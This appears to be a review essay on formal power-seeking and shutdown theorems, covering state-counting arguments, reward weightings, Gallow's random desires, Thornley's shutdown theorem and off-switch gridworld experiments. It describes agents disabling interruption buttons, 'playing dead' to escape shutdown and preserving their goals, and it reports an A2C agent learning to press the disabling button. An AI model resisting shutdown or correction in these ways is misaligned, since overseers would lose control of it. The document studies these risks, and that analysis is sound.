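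Turner replied that this is only one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most of them. Events in the imagined world don't change which messages the chatbot can write. If each sequence of messages leads to its own state, then for every goal that favours one message, a shuffled version of that goal favours another. The commenter had not meant to make a claim about most reward functions, and thought we should weight each goal by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues it.

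The two positions are compatible. The theorems give no reason to expect a takeover from this chatbot if its goal is random. But nobody picks the goal of a chatbot rewarded for sales at random, so the theorems don't show that such a chatbot is safe.

The example also omits the most relevant feature of real chatbots, which is that an operator can end the process that runs one, after which it writes nothing. If the state is the conversation, an ended conversation has only one possible continuation, while an active one has several. Representing this in the two-press example means merging the two "off" states, which raises the share favouring staying connected from a half back to two thirds. The result therefore depends on whether the modeller assumes that the chatbot can still write after it is switched off. Turner conceded that matters get more complicated when the environment contains the computer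 on which the agent runs.

### Whether the model is a matter of opinion

Turner once believed that the power-seeking results depend on subjective modelling decisions, but later rejected this view. To train a policy, engineers must choose a format for its inputs and outputs. In Pac-Man, the inputs might be game screens and the outputs numbered moves. If the next screen depends only on the current screen and the latest move, this format and the rules of the game together determine the whole MDP, so the MDP is a fact about the system.

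On this view, the suggestion that losing to the red ghost might be "5 googolplex" different states is a claim about the format. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) We can test the claim by looking at how the system encodes its screens, without training or running an agent, and for Pac-Man it is false. Turner accepted that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

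Another commenter agreed with the conclusion but not with this argument for it, because somebody still has to choose the format. An engineer could give Pac-Man three states: the start, being caught by the red ghost, and surviving forever. With only one outcome for death and one for survival, most goals no longer favour survival. That format would be useless for playing the game because it leaves out the maze, and a format with googolplexes of "game over" states would be far too unwieldy. The commenter thought practical formats lie between these extremes and probably lead to the same conclusion about power-seeking, but had no proof.

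Turner answered that the format does not have to be unique. To make a forecast, we consider the formats engineers might use and the goals they might give an agent in each, then apply the theorems case by case. If we thought that the three-outcome game was equally likely to have one "game over" screen or three, and that all shufflings of the utilities were equally likely, the forecast for survival would be the average of 2/3 and 2/5, or about 53%. This approach replaces the dispute about modelling with uncertainty about what engineers will do. Turner also thought it plausible that the choice of format makes little difference in practice, but did not claim that it does.

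This is a good answer when engineers specify an agent's inputs and we can define its goals over those inputs. The result is still not robust, because whoever chooses between a detailed "game over" screen and a blank one is probably not thinking about power-seeking.

### Dreamland

Thorstad describes a version of state splitting that engineers could build. They would replace the shutdown state in the eight-state example with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

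If the agent can also stay where it is, three such states are enough to copy everything it can do in either room. One state copies the entry hall and the other two copy the further states. The result that favoured the right-hand room over the left then implies that, at every discount rate and for most reward distributions, entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as entering either room.

For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, with rewards drawn independently and uniformly, a Dreamland of m states is the best place to end up for at least m/(m + 4) of goals. That is at least half of all goals when Dreamland has four states and at least 96% when it has a hundred, whereas the single shutdown state was best for about 24%.

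Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, but then the threat is not durable, because engineers could remove it by teaching agents about Dreamland. Alternatively, they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland hardly differ and would value them all about equally. Thorstad sympathizes with this answer but points out that if a hundred ways of counting sheep should together count as only one state, we can't conclude much about an agent's attitude to shutdown from somebody's choice to model shutdown as a single state.

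Turner's argument about formats does not avoid the dilemma. It succeeds against the "5 googolplex" states because those states do not exist in Pac-Man. But engineers could give an agent a Dreamland, and the agent's format would then contain a hundred sheep states. Turner's theory would predict that most goals defined over that format favour going to Dreamland, which is the first horn of the dilemma.

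But adding states to an agent's world does not give it a new goal, so the first horn doesn't provide an easy fix either. Consider an agent that wants a fast website and has no interest in sheep. All the states in Dreamland earn it the same reward and lead only to each other, so in Gunter and colleagues' terms Dreamland is equivalent to a single shutdown state. Building Dreamland raises the share of conceivable goals that favour shutdown without changing this agent's behaviour. It would help only if training made agents care about particular sheep.

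This makes the second horn the more natural choice, and a modified counting argument can survive it. We could merge the states on each side of the fork that every likely goal would value equally, then count the rest. Merging does not always increase the share of goals that favour shutdown. In one of Turner's grids, the agent can end up on one of two squares on the left or three on the right. The left has one shape, a triangle, and the right has two, a circle and a star. If each goal rewards one square, three of the five goals favour going right, and if each goal rewards one shape, two of the three do. However, deciding which states to merge requires a judgement about which differences agents are likely to care about, and that again requires a premise about how agents acquire goals.

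Merging states that are similar but not equivalent can also hide a way out of shutdown. Gunter and colleagues measure how far two states are from being equivalent by comparing their rewards and where each action leads. Suppose that every policy within some margin ε of optimal shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided that the agent cannot "play dead" by going to a state that closely resembles shutdown but has a way out. Adding such a state can produce near-optimal policies that never shut down, however little it differs from real shutdown. In a Dreamland with a hundred states, overlooking one exit would be enough to create this problem.

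### Networks that learn their own representation

Turner's argument about formats assumes that we can look up an agent's states. A language model's input is text, which we can easily look up, but two texts that differ only by a comma are different inputs. The network converts each text into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings. It is not obvious whether the list of states should consist of texts, embeddings, or something else.

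Gunter and colleagues define a state as the embedding of a possible input together with side information that the language model cannot see. The actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can produce, and the policy is the language model itself. A small change in an embedding can change the model's output only by a limited amount, so they can bound how fast the probability of eventual shutdown falls as inputs in deployment begin to differ from those in testing. They warn that the changes their bound allows may be impractically small. A more capable model may also make the problem harder, because it is better at telling a test from real use and so gives the two kinds of input more distinct embeddings.

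This result needs neither a reward function nor a count of goals. Embeddings provide distances between states, whereas the power-seeking theorems need a list of states to shuffle. Shuffling the coordinates of the embeddings instead can fail, as another of Turner's grids shows. The agent can go left and end up at (−1, −1) or go right and end up at (1, 1), and its reward is a weighted sum of the two coordinates. In the long run, going right is better if the sum of the weights is positive, and going left is better if it is negative. Swapping the weights does not change their sum, so the same direction is better for every goal in an orbit. That direction is left in some orbits and right in others, so the theorems imply nothing about which direction is better for most goals.

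Turner has since concluded that the theorems are informative about the goals an agent represents internally, in the concepts it uses for planning, and not about policies that are optimal for a training reward. If so, the relevant list is made up of distinctions the network has learned, which no engineer wrote down. A language model might treat a closed window, a killed process and replacement by a newer model as one outcome or as three. If it had two other outcomes to choose from, 1/3 of shuffled goals would favour some form of shutdown in the first case and 3/5 in the second. There may be a fact about which case holds, but inspecting the input format would not be enough to find it. We would have to study the network's internal workings or test its behaviour.

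Agents that learn or take notes while they work raise a related problem, because an MDP requires a fixed policy. Gunter and colleagues include the agent's memory in the state, so each original state splits into one state for every possible content of the memory. Ten adjustable 16-bit numbers turn one state into 2¹⁶⁰ states, or about 10⁴⁸. They point out that many of these states may never occur, and that for a language model we can estimate the probability of shutdown by running the model many times in a sandbox, without listing the states.

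However, the extra states matter a great deal when counting goals. If memory stops changing when the agent is switched off, it works like the record of lamp settings, not like the blog. An agent that stays on can reach an enormous number of memory contents, while one that is switched off keeps the contents it had. Almost all shuffled goals would then favour staying on, but mostly because they are goals about the contents of the agent's own memory.

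### Finer outcomes and infinite lists

Tarsney avoids one of these problems by separating the steps of a decision from its outcomes. Different paths through a decision tree can end in the same outcome, so "off [00]" and "off [01]" can both count as "off". This restores the comparison of one outcome with two, but someone still has to decide which endings count as the same outcome.

The argument about survival also depends on how outcomes are described. Tarsney's point that a surviving agent can match the result of its own destruction by doing nothing holds if outcomes describe only, say, how many paperclips exist at the end. If they also record whether the agent exists, a surviving agent can't produce the outcome in which it was destroyed. Relabelling the outcomes still allows a comparison between survival and destruction, but in general only the weaker "at least as likely" one. Tarsney also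 notes that absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is arguably impossible if outcomes are divided finely enough.

Turner and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions, and their measures become less useful as the list of states grows. Suppose one branch gives immediate access to 1,000 places where the agent can stay, and another to 10,000. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is about 0.9990 on the first branch and 0.9999 on the second, although ten out of eleven goals favour the second. If both branches offer infinitely many places, POWER is 1 on both.

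Counting goals fails in a different way, because the share that favours shutdown depends on the order in which we list them. Suppose there are infinitely many ways to be shut down (D₁, D₂ and so on) and infinitely many ways to survive (S₁, S₂ and so on), and that each outcome has one goal that rewards it alone. If we list every outcome once in the order D₁, S₁, D₂, S₂ and so on, about half of the goals in any long stretch favour shutdown. If we list the same outcomes in the order D₁, S₁, S₂, D₂, S₃, S₄ and so on, about a third do.

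We also can't solve this by treating all the goals as equally likely. If each has the same positive probability, however small, the probabilities add up to infinity, and if each has a probability of zero, they add up to zero. We have to choose a measure, a rule that assigns a weight to every set of goals, and the size of the majority depends on that rule.

When outcomes vary continuously, whether the tendency appears can depend on how we measure them. Suppose an agent will end up with a square plot of land whose sides can be any length up to one kilometre, and each goal favours one particular size. The agent first chooses between a branch that leads to sides shorter than half a kilometre and one that leads to longer sides. If we spread the goals evenly over lengths, half of them favour each branch, so there is no tendency to acquire more land. If we spread them evenly over areas, three quarters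 of them favour the larger plots, because the smaller plots cover only a quarter of the range of areas.

Gunter and colleagues suggest handling continuous environments with a fine enough grid of discrete states. This is reasonable for a known reward function that changes gradually between states, because the error shrinks as the grid gets finer. But when we count goals, the answer depends on how we draw the grid. Equal steps in length produce a tie, while equal steps in area produce a three-to-one majority for more land, however small the steps are.

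## What the theorems assume about reward functions

Even when everyone agrees on the list of states, we still have to decide how likely each reward function is. The theorems count reward functions, which gives each one equal weight. Other weightings can strengthen, remove or reverse the tendency to avoid shutdown.

### Equal weights

The simplest way to get equal weights is to draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution. The examples so far used the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, but Turner and colleagues allow any other, such as one that gives most states zero reward and a few states a very large one. Because every state has the same distribution, shutdown is as likely as any other state to have a high reward. Because the draws are independent, knowing one state's reward doesn't help predict another's, even if the two states differ by a single pixel. Together,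 these assumptions make every shuffled version of a reward function as likely as the original. So if ties have zero probability, death is the best of Pac-Man's three outcomes for a third of goals, whatever the distribution.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that counting each member of an orbit equally is also a weighting, and that in practice people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

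Suppose we give each of the two shufflings that favour death a weight of 0.4, and the four that favour survival a weight of 0.05 each. Death is then optimal with probability 0.8, even though four of the six shufflings favour survival.

With one way to die and n ways to survive, suppose that each shuffling that favours death is w times as likely as each one that favours survival. The probability that death is optimal is then

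w/(w + n)

In the example, w is 8 and n is 2. The tendency to survive disappears when w equals n, so a larger majority takes a stronger bias to overturn. In Pac-Man, a bias by a factor of 2 is enough. In the lamp example, a connected agent could produce 512 records of the lamp's settings and a disconnected agent only one, so the bias would have to be a factor of 512.

### Simple goals

One common proposal is to give simple goals more weight. We can measure a goal's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and halve the goal's weight for every extra bit.

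In an online discussion, one of Turner's co-authors argued that the majority would still roughly hold after this change. If a goal favours death and has a program of K bits, adding an instruction to shuffle the states produces a goal that favours survival and has a slightly longer program. If N different shufflings do this, the N new goals should together outweigh the original.

Two commenters found gaps in this argument. The longer program has to specify which of the N shufflings to use, which takes about log₂ N bits and divides each new goal's weight by N. It also has to work out which shufflings are suitable, and for that it needs a description of the whole environment. If this takes c further bits, the total weight of the new goals is

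N × 2^−(K + log₂ N + c) = 2^−K × 2^−c

N cancels out, so having more ways to survive no longer raises the lower bound. For c = 100, the argument guarantees only that survival gets at least about 10⁻³⁰ times as much weight as death. Turner's co-author withdrew the claim. The true ratio could be far higher than this bound, but nobody in the discussion proved that it is.

In the lamp example, suppose each goal rewards either "off" or one particular record of the lamp's settings, and that naming one of the 512 records takes 9 bits more than naming "off". The 512 goals about the lamp then have the same total weight as the single goal of being off, because 512 × 2⁻⁹ = 1. The share of the weight on goals that favor staying connected falls from 99.8% to half. Some records, such as "lit throughout", have shorter descriptions, which would raise the share above half. The tendency can therefore persist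 under a preference for simple goals, but its size depends on which goals are easy to describe, which depends partly on the programming language.

### Goals about items

Many goals concern features that states share, such as what the agent is holding. Suppose the agent can hold apples, bricks and coins, and a state's reward is the sum of the number of each item held times a weight for that item. If we draw the three weights independently, each as likely to be negative as positive, the majorities differ from those we get by shuffling states.

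| First option | Second option | Share favouring the second, shuffling states | Share favouring the second, random item weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shut down with nothing | Stay on with one item of any kind | 3/4 | 7/8 |
| Take one item of any kind | Take two items of the same kind | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| Shut down with nothing | Stay on with one item of every kind | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first two rows, the second option is worse only if the agent dislikes all three kinds of item, which has a probability of 1/8. Shuffling states produces a tie in the second row because each option leads to three states. But an agent that likes one coin likes two coins more, so the rewards of these states are not independent. This gives agents a reason to acquire resources even when both options lead to the same number of states.

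The reason depends on the goal. For example, an agent that wants exactly one coin has no use for a second. In the third row, the agent can't choose what it holds, so staying on is better only if the three weights add up to more than zero. The first row also assumes that being off has no value of its own. If we give being off a random weight like those of the items, the share of reward functions that favour staying on returns to 3/4. With rewards of this kind, the tendency to favour staying on remains when the agent can choose among items, but can disappear when it can't.

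### Goals that designers choose

The weights of 0.4 and 0.05 correspond to a simple model of design in which engineers want Pac-Man to choose death, which stands for shutdown, and succeed 70% of the time. When they fail, they produce one of the six shufflings at random. Each shuffling that favours death then has a probability of 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.4, and each of the others has a probability of 0.05. If there were 512 ways to survive instead of two, the probability that death is optimal would fall only from 80% to about 70%, because in this model the number of ways to survive matters only when the engineers fail.

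Most engineers want an agent that does something useful, though, which can strengthen the tendency. Someone who builds a cleaning robot will reward clean floors, and the robot can't clean while it is off. In the four-cell corridor, three quarters of the single-cell goals favoured staying out of the shutdown cell. If the designer rewards only standing in cell C, a patient agent will certainly stay out. A commenter in another online discussion noted that the reward functions people write usually let an agent earn points repeatedly, which gives it a further reason to keep running.

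Turner and colleagues write that, without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking where their conditions hold. They add that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify good rewards, but that it may still be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that this difficulty "must be argued for, not assumed". Without such an argument, we learn at most that designers should use some judgement.

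This is a fair description of what the theorems prove. The cleaning robot example provides part of the missing argument, but only for designers who reward the task and forget about shutdown. If they also reward the robot for accepting shutdown, and choose the right amounts, the tendency can reverse.

### Goals about whole histories

Rewards for single states in an MDP cannot express some goals. If the state records only whether the lamp is off, dark or lit, no reward function over these states can express the goal of making the lamp blink, because blinking is a pattern over several steps. A more general way to represent goals is to assign a number, called a utility, to each complete history.

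Turner found in 2021 that the power-seeking results extend to such goals. The results apply when an agent maximizes expected utility over a finite set of options, each of which gives probabilities for a finite set of outcomes. The agent doesn't have to be in an MDP or see the full state of its environment. The outcomes can be whole histories, but the results then depend on what the histories contain.

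The tendency to seek power can be much stronger when utilities are assigned to histories of what the agent observes than when rewards are assigned to states. If rewards for states are summed, the best history of the lamp for a connected agent is always "lit throughout" or "dark throughout". With arbitrary utilities for histories, any of the 512 histories may be the best, so the majority for staying connected rises from two thirds to 99.8%. Turner suggested that a randomly chosen utility function over observation histories might therefore be far more dangerous than a randomly chosen reward function.

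If the histories also contain the agent's actions, the tendency disappears, as it did in the regular tree of button presses. Turner concluded that instrumental convergence comes from the agent caring about what happens in the world rather than about what it does.

Many real instructions combine a desired outcome with a rule about the agent's own conduct. A user might ask a coding agent to speed up a website and never delete customer data. Suppose that an agent has independent uniform utilities between 0 and 1 for the lamp being off, dark or lit, plus a bonus for pressing the button that disconnects it. Without the bonus, staying connected is optimal for 67% of goals. A bonus of 0.5 reduces this to 21%, and a bonus of 1 reduces it to zero. A rule about conduct can therefore remove the tendency to stay connected if it has enough weight, even when the rest of the goal is random.

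### Goals the agent does not have

Thorstad has a more basic objection, which he calls the "motivational inertness" of shuffling. Suppose an agent in the eight-state example values the states X, S, ℓ₀, ℓ₁, ℓ₂, r₀, r₁ and r₂ at

(3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1)

The reward vector's highest value, 3, is for shutdown, X, so in the long run the agent does best to shut down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 2s, the agent should go left, and if we swap it with one of the 1s in the right-hand room, the agent should go right. The vector can be shuffled in 1,680 different ways. For an agent that maximizes its average reward, shutdown is best in 321 of them, entering one of the rooms is best in 1,210, and 149 are tied.

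None of this affects what the agent does, because it acts on its own values, not shuffled versions of them. So Thorstad thinks the count must be about agents we could easily have built instead. On this reading, an agent that accepts shutdown does so by luck, because a slightly different design or training environment would probably have made it avoid shutdown.

Thorstad then describes a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but this does not mean Thorstad could easily have become that person. If we add blackmail and murder as options, three quarters of the ways to reassign the values favour a crime, yet adding these options does not make him any more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks the same holds for an intelligent agent that can learn values and has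 had reasonably good training.

The count of reward functions can also describe our ignorance of an agent's goals. Turner and colleagues treat a distribution over reward functions as a possible description of "our prior beliefs", for example when we know the environment of a future system but not the details of its reward function. Such a forecast doesn't require the agent to know about the other goals or to have come close to having them. Similarly, if you draw a card from a deck and keep it face down, I should think it is probably not a spade, even though its suit is already fixed.

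This answers the objection about psychology, but it makes the forecast depend on what we know. Excluding ties, the count for Thorstad's vector gives odds of almost four to one against shutdown. We could cancel these odds with evidence that is four times as likely if the agent's goal favours shutdown as if it doesn't. In the case of the old lady, we know so much about how people acquire their values that this evidence far outweighs the count. For an AI system, the evidence would have to come from how its designers and training select its goals. Ignorance also gives us no basis for choosing a list of states, and the last section showed that different lists give different odds.

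### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts the reading based on ignorance and asks how much we can predict from it. The paper imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to each "world", or way that things could turn out. Gallow doubts that we should treat an AI system's desires as random, since training it for a task probably makes it more likely to want to do that task, but grants the assumption for the sake of argument.

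Gallow's main requirements for random desires are that:

- the expected value of every world is the same;
- values above and below this average are equally likely;
- the value of one world tells us nothing about the value of another.

Gallow also assumes that a world's description includes the action Sia chose, so Sia might value the same number of paperclips differently depending on how it got them.

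Under these conditions, in any single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, even if one destroys Sia and the other makes it rich. With three or more actions, some may be more likely than others to be the best overall, but each of n actions has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being best (25% for three actions).

Gallow still finds three biases. The first is towards actions that leave less to chance. The proof assumes that the values of worlds follow a bell curve. Suppose two actions each have one guaranteed result and a third has two equally likely results. The third action's expected value is the average of two random values, which is usually less extreme than a single random value, so the action is less likely to be either the best or the worst. Sia chooses it about 30% of the time and each of the others about 35% of the time. If the third action had very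 many equally likely results, Sia would choose it about 25% of the time.

The second bias is towards Sia keeping its present desires. Suppose that Sia can either keep them and later choose between a and b, or replace them with desires that would make it choose a. If it keeps them, it gets whichever of two worlds it now prefers, and if it replaces them, it gets a third world. If the values of the three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better with a probability of 2/3. Gallow expects this reasoning to apply to many decisions, but doesn't claim that the same holds in every one.

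The third bias is towards having more choices later. Suppose that Sia sees one of ten prizes each day and must either take it and end the game or wait. Sia's desires are random, so the first prize has a one in ten chance of being the one Sia most wants, and Sia waits on the first day 90% of the time. This does not contradict the tie between pairs of actions, because "wait" is the first step of nine different plans. Sia is still equally likely to prefer either of the first two prizes to the other.

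Turner and colleagues' forks rely on the same effect, but Gallow shows that this effect differs from a bias towards survival. In one example, Sia can either choose a safe option, which ends the game and keeps it alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so Sia will probably play at least once. If it plays three times, it has a 42% chance of dying.

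Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. Enhancement may even leave more to chance, because Sia can't predict what it will choose once it is smarter. Trying to eliminate humans could also have very uncertain results and might reduce Sia's options. Even where a bias makes a choice more likely, that choice can still be unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither.

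Gallow's results match those of Turner and colleagues for the eight-state example, where shutdown leaves one future and the rooms leave several. The researchers disagree about how far to generalize from such examples. Gallow assigns no probabilities to the decisions Sia might face, so we can't infer from the results how often survival will go together with having more choices.

### Replies to Gallow

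Tarsney treats resources, information and cognitive enhancement as clear ways to increase an agent's power to achieve its goals. Gallow agrees that power is useful if an agent gives up nothing to get it, but says the same of birthday candles. His argument depends on whether his agent, Sia, would give up something else for power. Tarsney answers that almost any agent would accept a small risk to take an option that improves its chances whatever outcome it prefers. This answer works because Tarsney allows different actions to lead to the same outcome, while Gallow counts worlds as different whenever the actions differ. Gallow's choice allows for Sia caring how it achieves its ends, but it also treats a preference about the method as no less likely to be strong than a preference about the result.

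Gallow's independence assumption is also open to question. If Sia values a world with one coin, we should expect it to value a world with two coins, and probably one with two coins and a slightly different cloud overhead. In the example with apples, bricks and coins, this kind of connection gave a majority of 7/8 for taking two items, where Gallow's conditions require a tie. This result assumes that Sia's desires depend on items in a regular way, but not that we know which items it likes. Gallow's finding that random desires produce no bias towards resources therefore depends on a particular idea of randomness, just as Turner and colleagues' majorities do.

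In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge Gallow's results by denying that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals in order to achieve them. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent does not fail to take the means to any goal it has.

Gallow's model avoids this problem by assuming that Sia compares whole futures before changing its desires, using the desires it has then. If Sia wants as many paperclips as possible over the next century, and changing its desires would mean fewer paperclips, then the change is a worse option by its current desires. The bias towards keeping its desires therefore requires goals about the future. An agent that wants only to follow a rule now, for as long as it has that rule, would have no such reason to make sure it still follows the rule tomorrow.

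## Hand-designed shutdown actions and gridworld experiments

An agent can avoid shutdown only if its actions affect whether shutdown happens, whatever its goals are. In the corridor, the agent stays on unless it walks into X. Gridworlds built to study shutdown usually contain a mechanism that can stop the agent without its choosing to stop, and a way for the agent to disable that mechanism. The designer also sets the distances and rewards, which often determine the best policy before anyone trains an agent.

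### The off-switch environment

The best-known example is the off-switch environment that Leike and colleagues published in 2017. A robot in a warehouse has to reach a goal through a narrow corridor containing an interruption tile, which has a 50% chance of freezing the robot until the episode ends at step 100. The robot can first detour to a button that disables the tile. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode. Each step gives a reward of -1, including steps the robot spends frozen.

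*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment, gives the lengths of the two routes. The direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 if nothing freezes the robot. The route past the button takes 12 steps and always earns 38. A frozen robot ends up with −100, so the direct route earns on average

0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29

and pressing the button is better by 67. Leike and colleagues wanted a robot that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. They therefore based their hidden safety score only on episodes without an interruption, where the direct route wins by 42 to 38.

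This layout makes avoidance easy to detect. The button has one function and lies off the shortest path, so a competent robot has no other reason to go there. Avoidance would be harder to detect in an office full of computers, where an agent could have many reasons to open the program that controls its own off switch.

Other features make avoidance almost inevitable for an agent that maximizes reward. The table changes one of them at a time.

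| Design | Direct route | Route past the button | Optimal policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As built | −29 | 38 | Press the button |
| An interrupted episode earns 0 | 21 | 38 | Press the button |
| The tile has a 2% chance of freezing the robot | 39.2 | 38 | Accept the risk |
| The tile holds the robot for 5 steps, then releases it | 39.5 | 38 | Accept the risk |
| An interrupted episode earns 42 | 42 | 38 | Accept the risk |

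The optimal policy changes at a risk of about 2.8%, a pause of 8 steps, or a payment of 34 for an interrupted episode. The original design is far from all three thresholds. It also has only one goal, chosen by its designers, so it can't test a claim about most reward functions.

The environment also leaves out the reason for the interruptions. In the story, the robot sometimes has to stop so that it doesn't collide with other workers. But the workers are not on the grid and collisions carry no penalty, so the robot can't learn why anyone would want it to stop.

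Even when the shutdown button is labelled, a poor measure can fail to detect that an agent is avoiding shutdown. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes an agent that will shut down unless it chooses an action called "disable" within its first two steps. The paper's method penalizes actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals, such as staying on. If the method compares disabling the switch with waiting for one step, the penalty is only 1, because an agent that waits can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty rises to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99, if the comparison is with doing nothing until shutdown.

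### Two algorithms with the same reward

Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the off-switch environment for a million steps per run. Only A2C learned to press the button.

A2C learns from the rewards that follow its own moves, so every frozen episode discourages it from taking the direct route. Rainbow estimates how much reward it could get from each cell if it made the best possible moves from then on. The tile froze the robot by replacing its chosen move, left, with the move up, which got it nowhere. Rainbow's training data recorded the replacement move, so Rainbow could learn that moving up on that tile was useless, but the data never showed moving left failing. Leike and colleagues had to adjust their software to record the replacement move, and they note that the result depends on this.

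In this experiment, A2C learned from reward to avoid shutdown, but the reward alone did not determine the outcome. Pressing the button is the optimal policy in the environment as built, yet only A2C learned to press it, while Rainbow did not.

Small changes to a grid can also reverse a result. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) tested a method that moves an interrupted agent into a simulation, where it continues to earn reward. With a simplified version of the method, the agent never learned to disable its kill switch in 10,000 trials with 50 interruptions each. But after the switch was moved by one cell and the reward for most of the grid was set to zero, the agent disabled the switch every time. The full method still worked in the modified grid.

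### Language models on the same grid

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the off-switch environment to four language models as a grid of text symbols. The models had not been trained on this environment, and the prompt contained only the grid, the agent's symbol and the available moves. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

| Model | Average reward | Hidden safety score |
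| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −46.6 | −45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | −33.4 | −17.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −8.9 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

The GPT models' scores mostly reflect a failure to find the goal, since a model that never reached it would score −50. They are not evidence that the models resist interruption. The Qwen models' scores may not show that those models are safe, because a model that pressed the button every time would score 38 in both columns.

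Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect safety score, about what we would expect from a model that always took the direct route. When Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning, they found that it treated the interruption tile, marked "I", as an item to collect and not as something that could stop it. After the tile froze the model, its reasoning described the item as picked up.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller language models with reinforcement learning, but only in four other environments. They therefore didn't test whether a language model would learn from rewards to press the button, as A2C did.

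### Paying an agent to shut down

The obvious remedy suggested by the table of designs is to reward the agent for being shut down. The size of the reward matters because, as Leike and colleagues point out, an agent that earns 0 after shutdown has a reason to prevent shutdown if it expects positive rewards and to cause it if it expects negative ones. Gunter and colleagues describe an earlier model in which all rewards are negative except for a zero at shutdown. An optimal agent that knows its environment then goes to the shutdown state by itself, which in the corridor means walking straight into X.

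Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines a shutdown reward meant to leave the agent indifferent, set equal to what the agent would otherwise expect to receive once it has reached the button. The agent then has no preference about what happens at the button, but it may still prefer not to go near it. It accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the button if doing so brings even a small benefit, for example because it can use the button's parts for something else.

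The warehouse example has the same weakness. A reward of 42 for an interrupted episode makes the direct route better by 4, but only because the detour takes four extra steps. A coin worth 5 on the detour would raise its value to 43, and the robot would again disable the tile. Carey therefore considers a reward equal to what the agent would expect to receive if it avoided shutdown altogether.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tests rewards of different sizes in a grid with two shutdown tiles. Each tile has its own button that disables it, and on one of the tiles the agent can also refuse to shut down. The agent is a small neural network that chooses a direction and decides whether to accept shutdown. When it had no option to refuse, it reached its goal in 48% of runs that began with both tiles active and in all runs that began with both disabled. The network had first trained on 512 episodes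 of optimal routes, some of which went past one or both buttons. It had therefore already seen how to disable the tiles, so we can't conclude that it learned to use the buttons from reward alone.

### Thornley's theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result that does not depend on a grid or on counting goals. Thornley's "shutdown problem" is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the theorem and its assumptions.

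In a "shutdown-influencing state", the agent has three options. If it leaves the button alone, somebody will press it with probability g. The agent can reduce this probability to f or raise it to h. Thornley assumes that the agent:

- ranks two options in the same way whatever else is available;
- has transitive preferences, so if it likes X at least as much as Y and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z;
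- prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects;
- does not mind if probability shifts between prospects it is indifferent between;
- plans ahead by predicting its own later choices;
- is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did in shutdown-influencing states.

According to the theorem, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

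For an agent that maximizes expected reward, we can calculate how much it gains by preventing the pressing. If the unpressed outcome is worth U and the pressed outcome P, the gain is

(g − f)(U − P)

In the warehouse, g is 0.5, f is 0 and U − P = 42 − (−100) = 142, so the gain is 71. Subtracting 4 for the detour gives the 67 we found earlier.

The last assumption means that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Without this assumption, a strong enough dislike of tampering would stop the agent from doing it. In the warehouse, a penalty of more than 67 for pressing the button would be enough. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents to have such a dislike.

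### An agent that has been asked to stop

Thorstad objects that the theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to do anything. He gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog has an unconditional preference for eating it, but also a conditional preference for letting go if told to, so it drops the thing when Thorstad gives the order.

Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to Thornley's model, in which a person can ask the agent to shut down. A request can change the agent's choice in two ways. First, it can give the agent information, since people rarely ask for an emergency stop without a reason. Suppose that somebody in the warehouse asks the robot to stop only when a worker is in the corridor, and that a collision has a value of −200. After a request, walking on is worth 42 − 200 = −158 and freezing is worth −100, so the robot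 now prefers to freeze, even if it has no objection to tampering.

The second way is by changing what the agent's actions mean. Blocking the button after a request is disobedience. An agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent between a history in which it disobeyed and one in which it complied, so Thornley's last assumption fails for such an agent.

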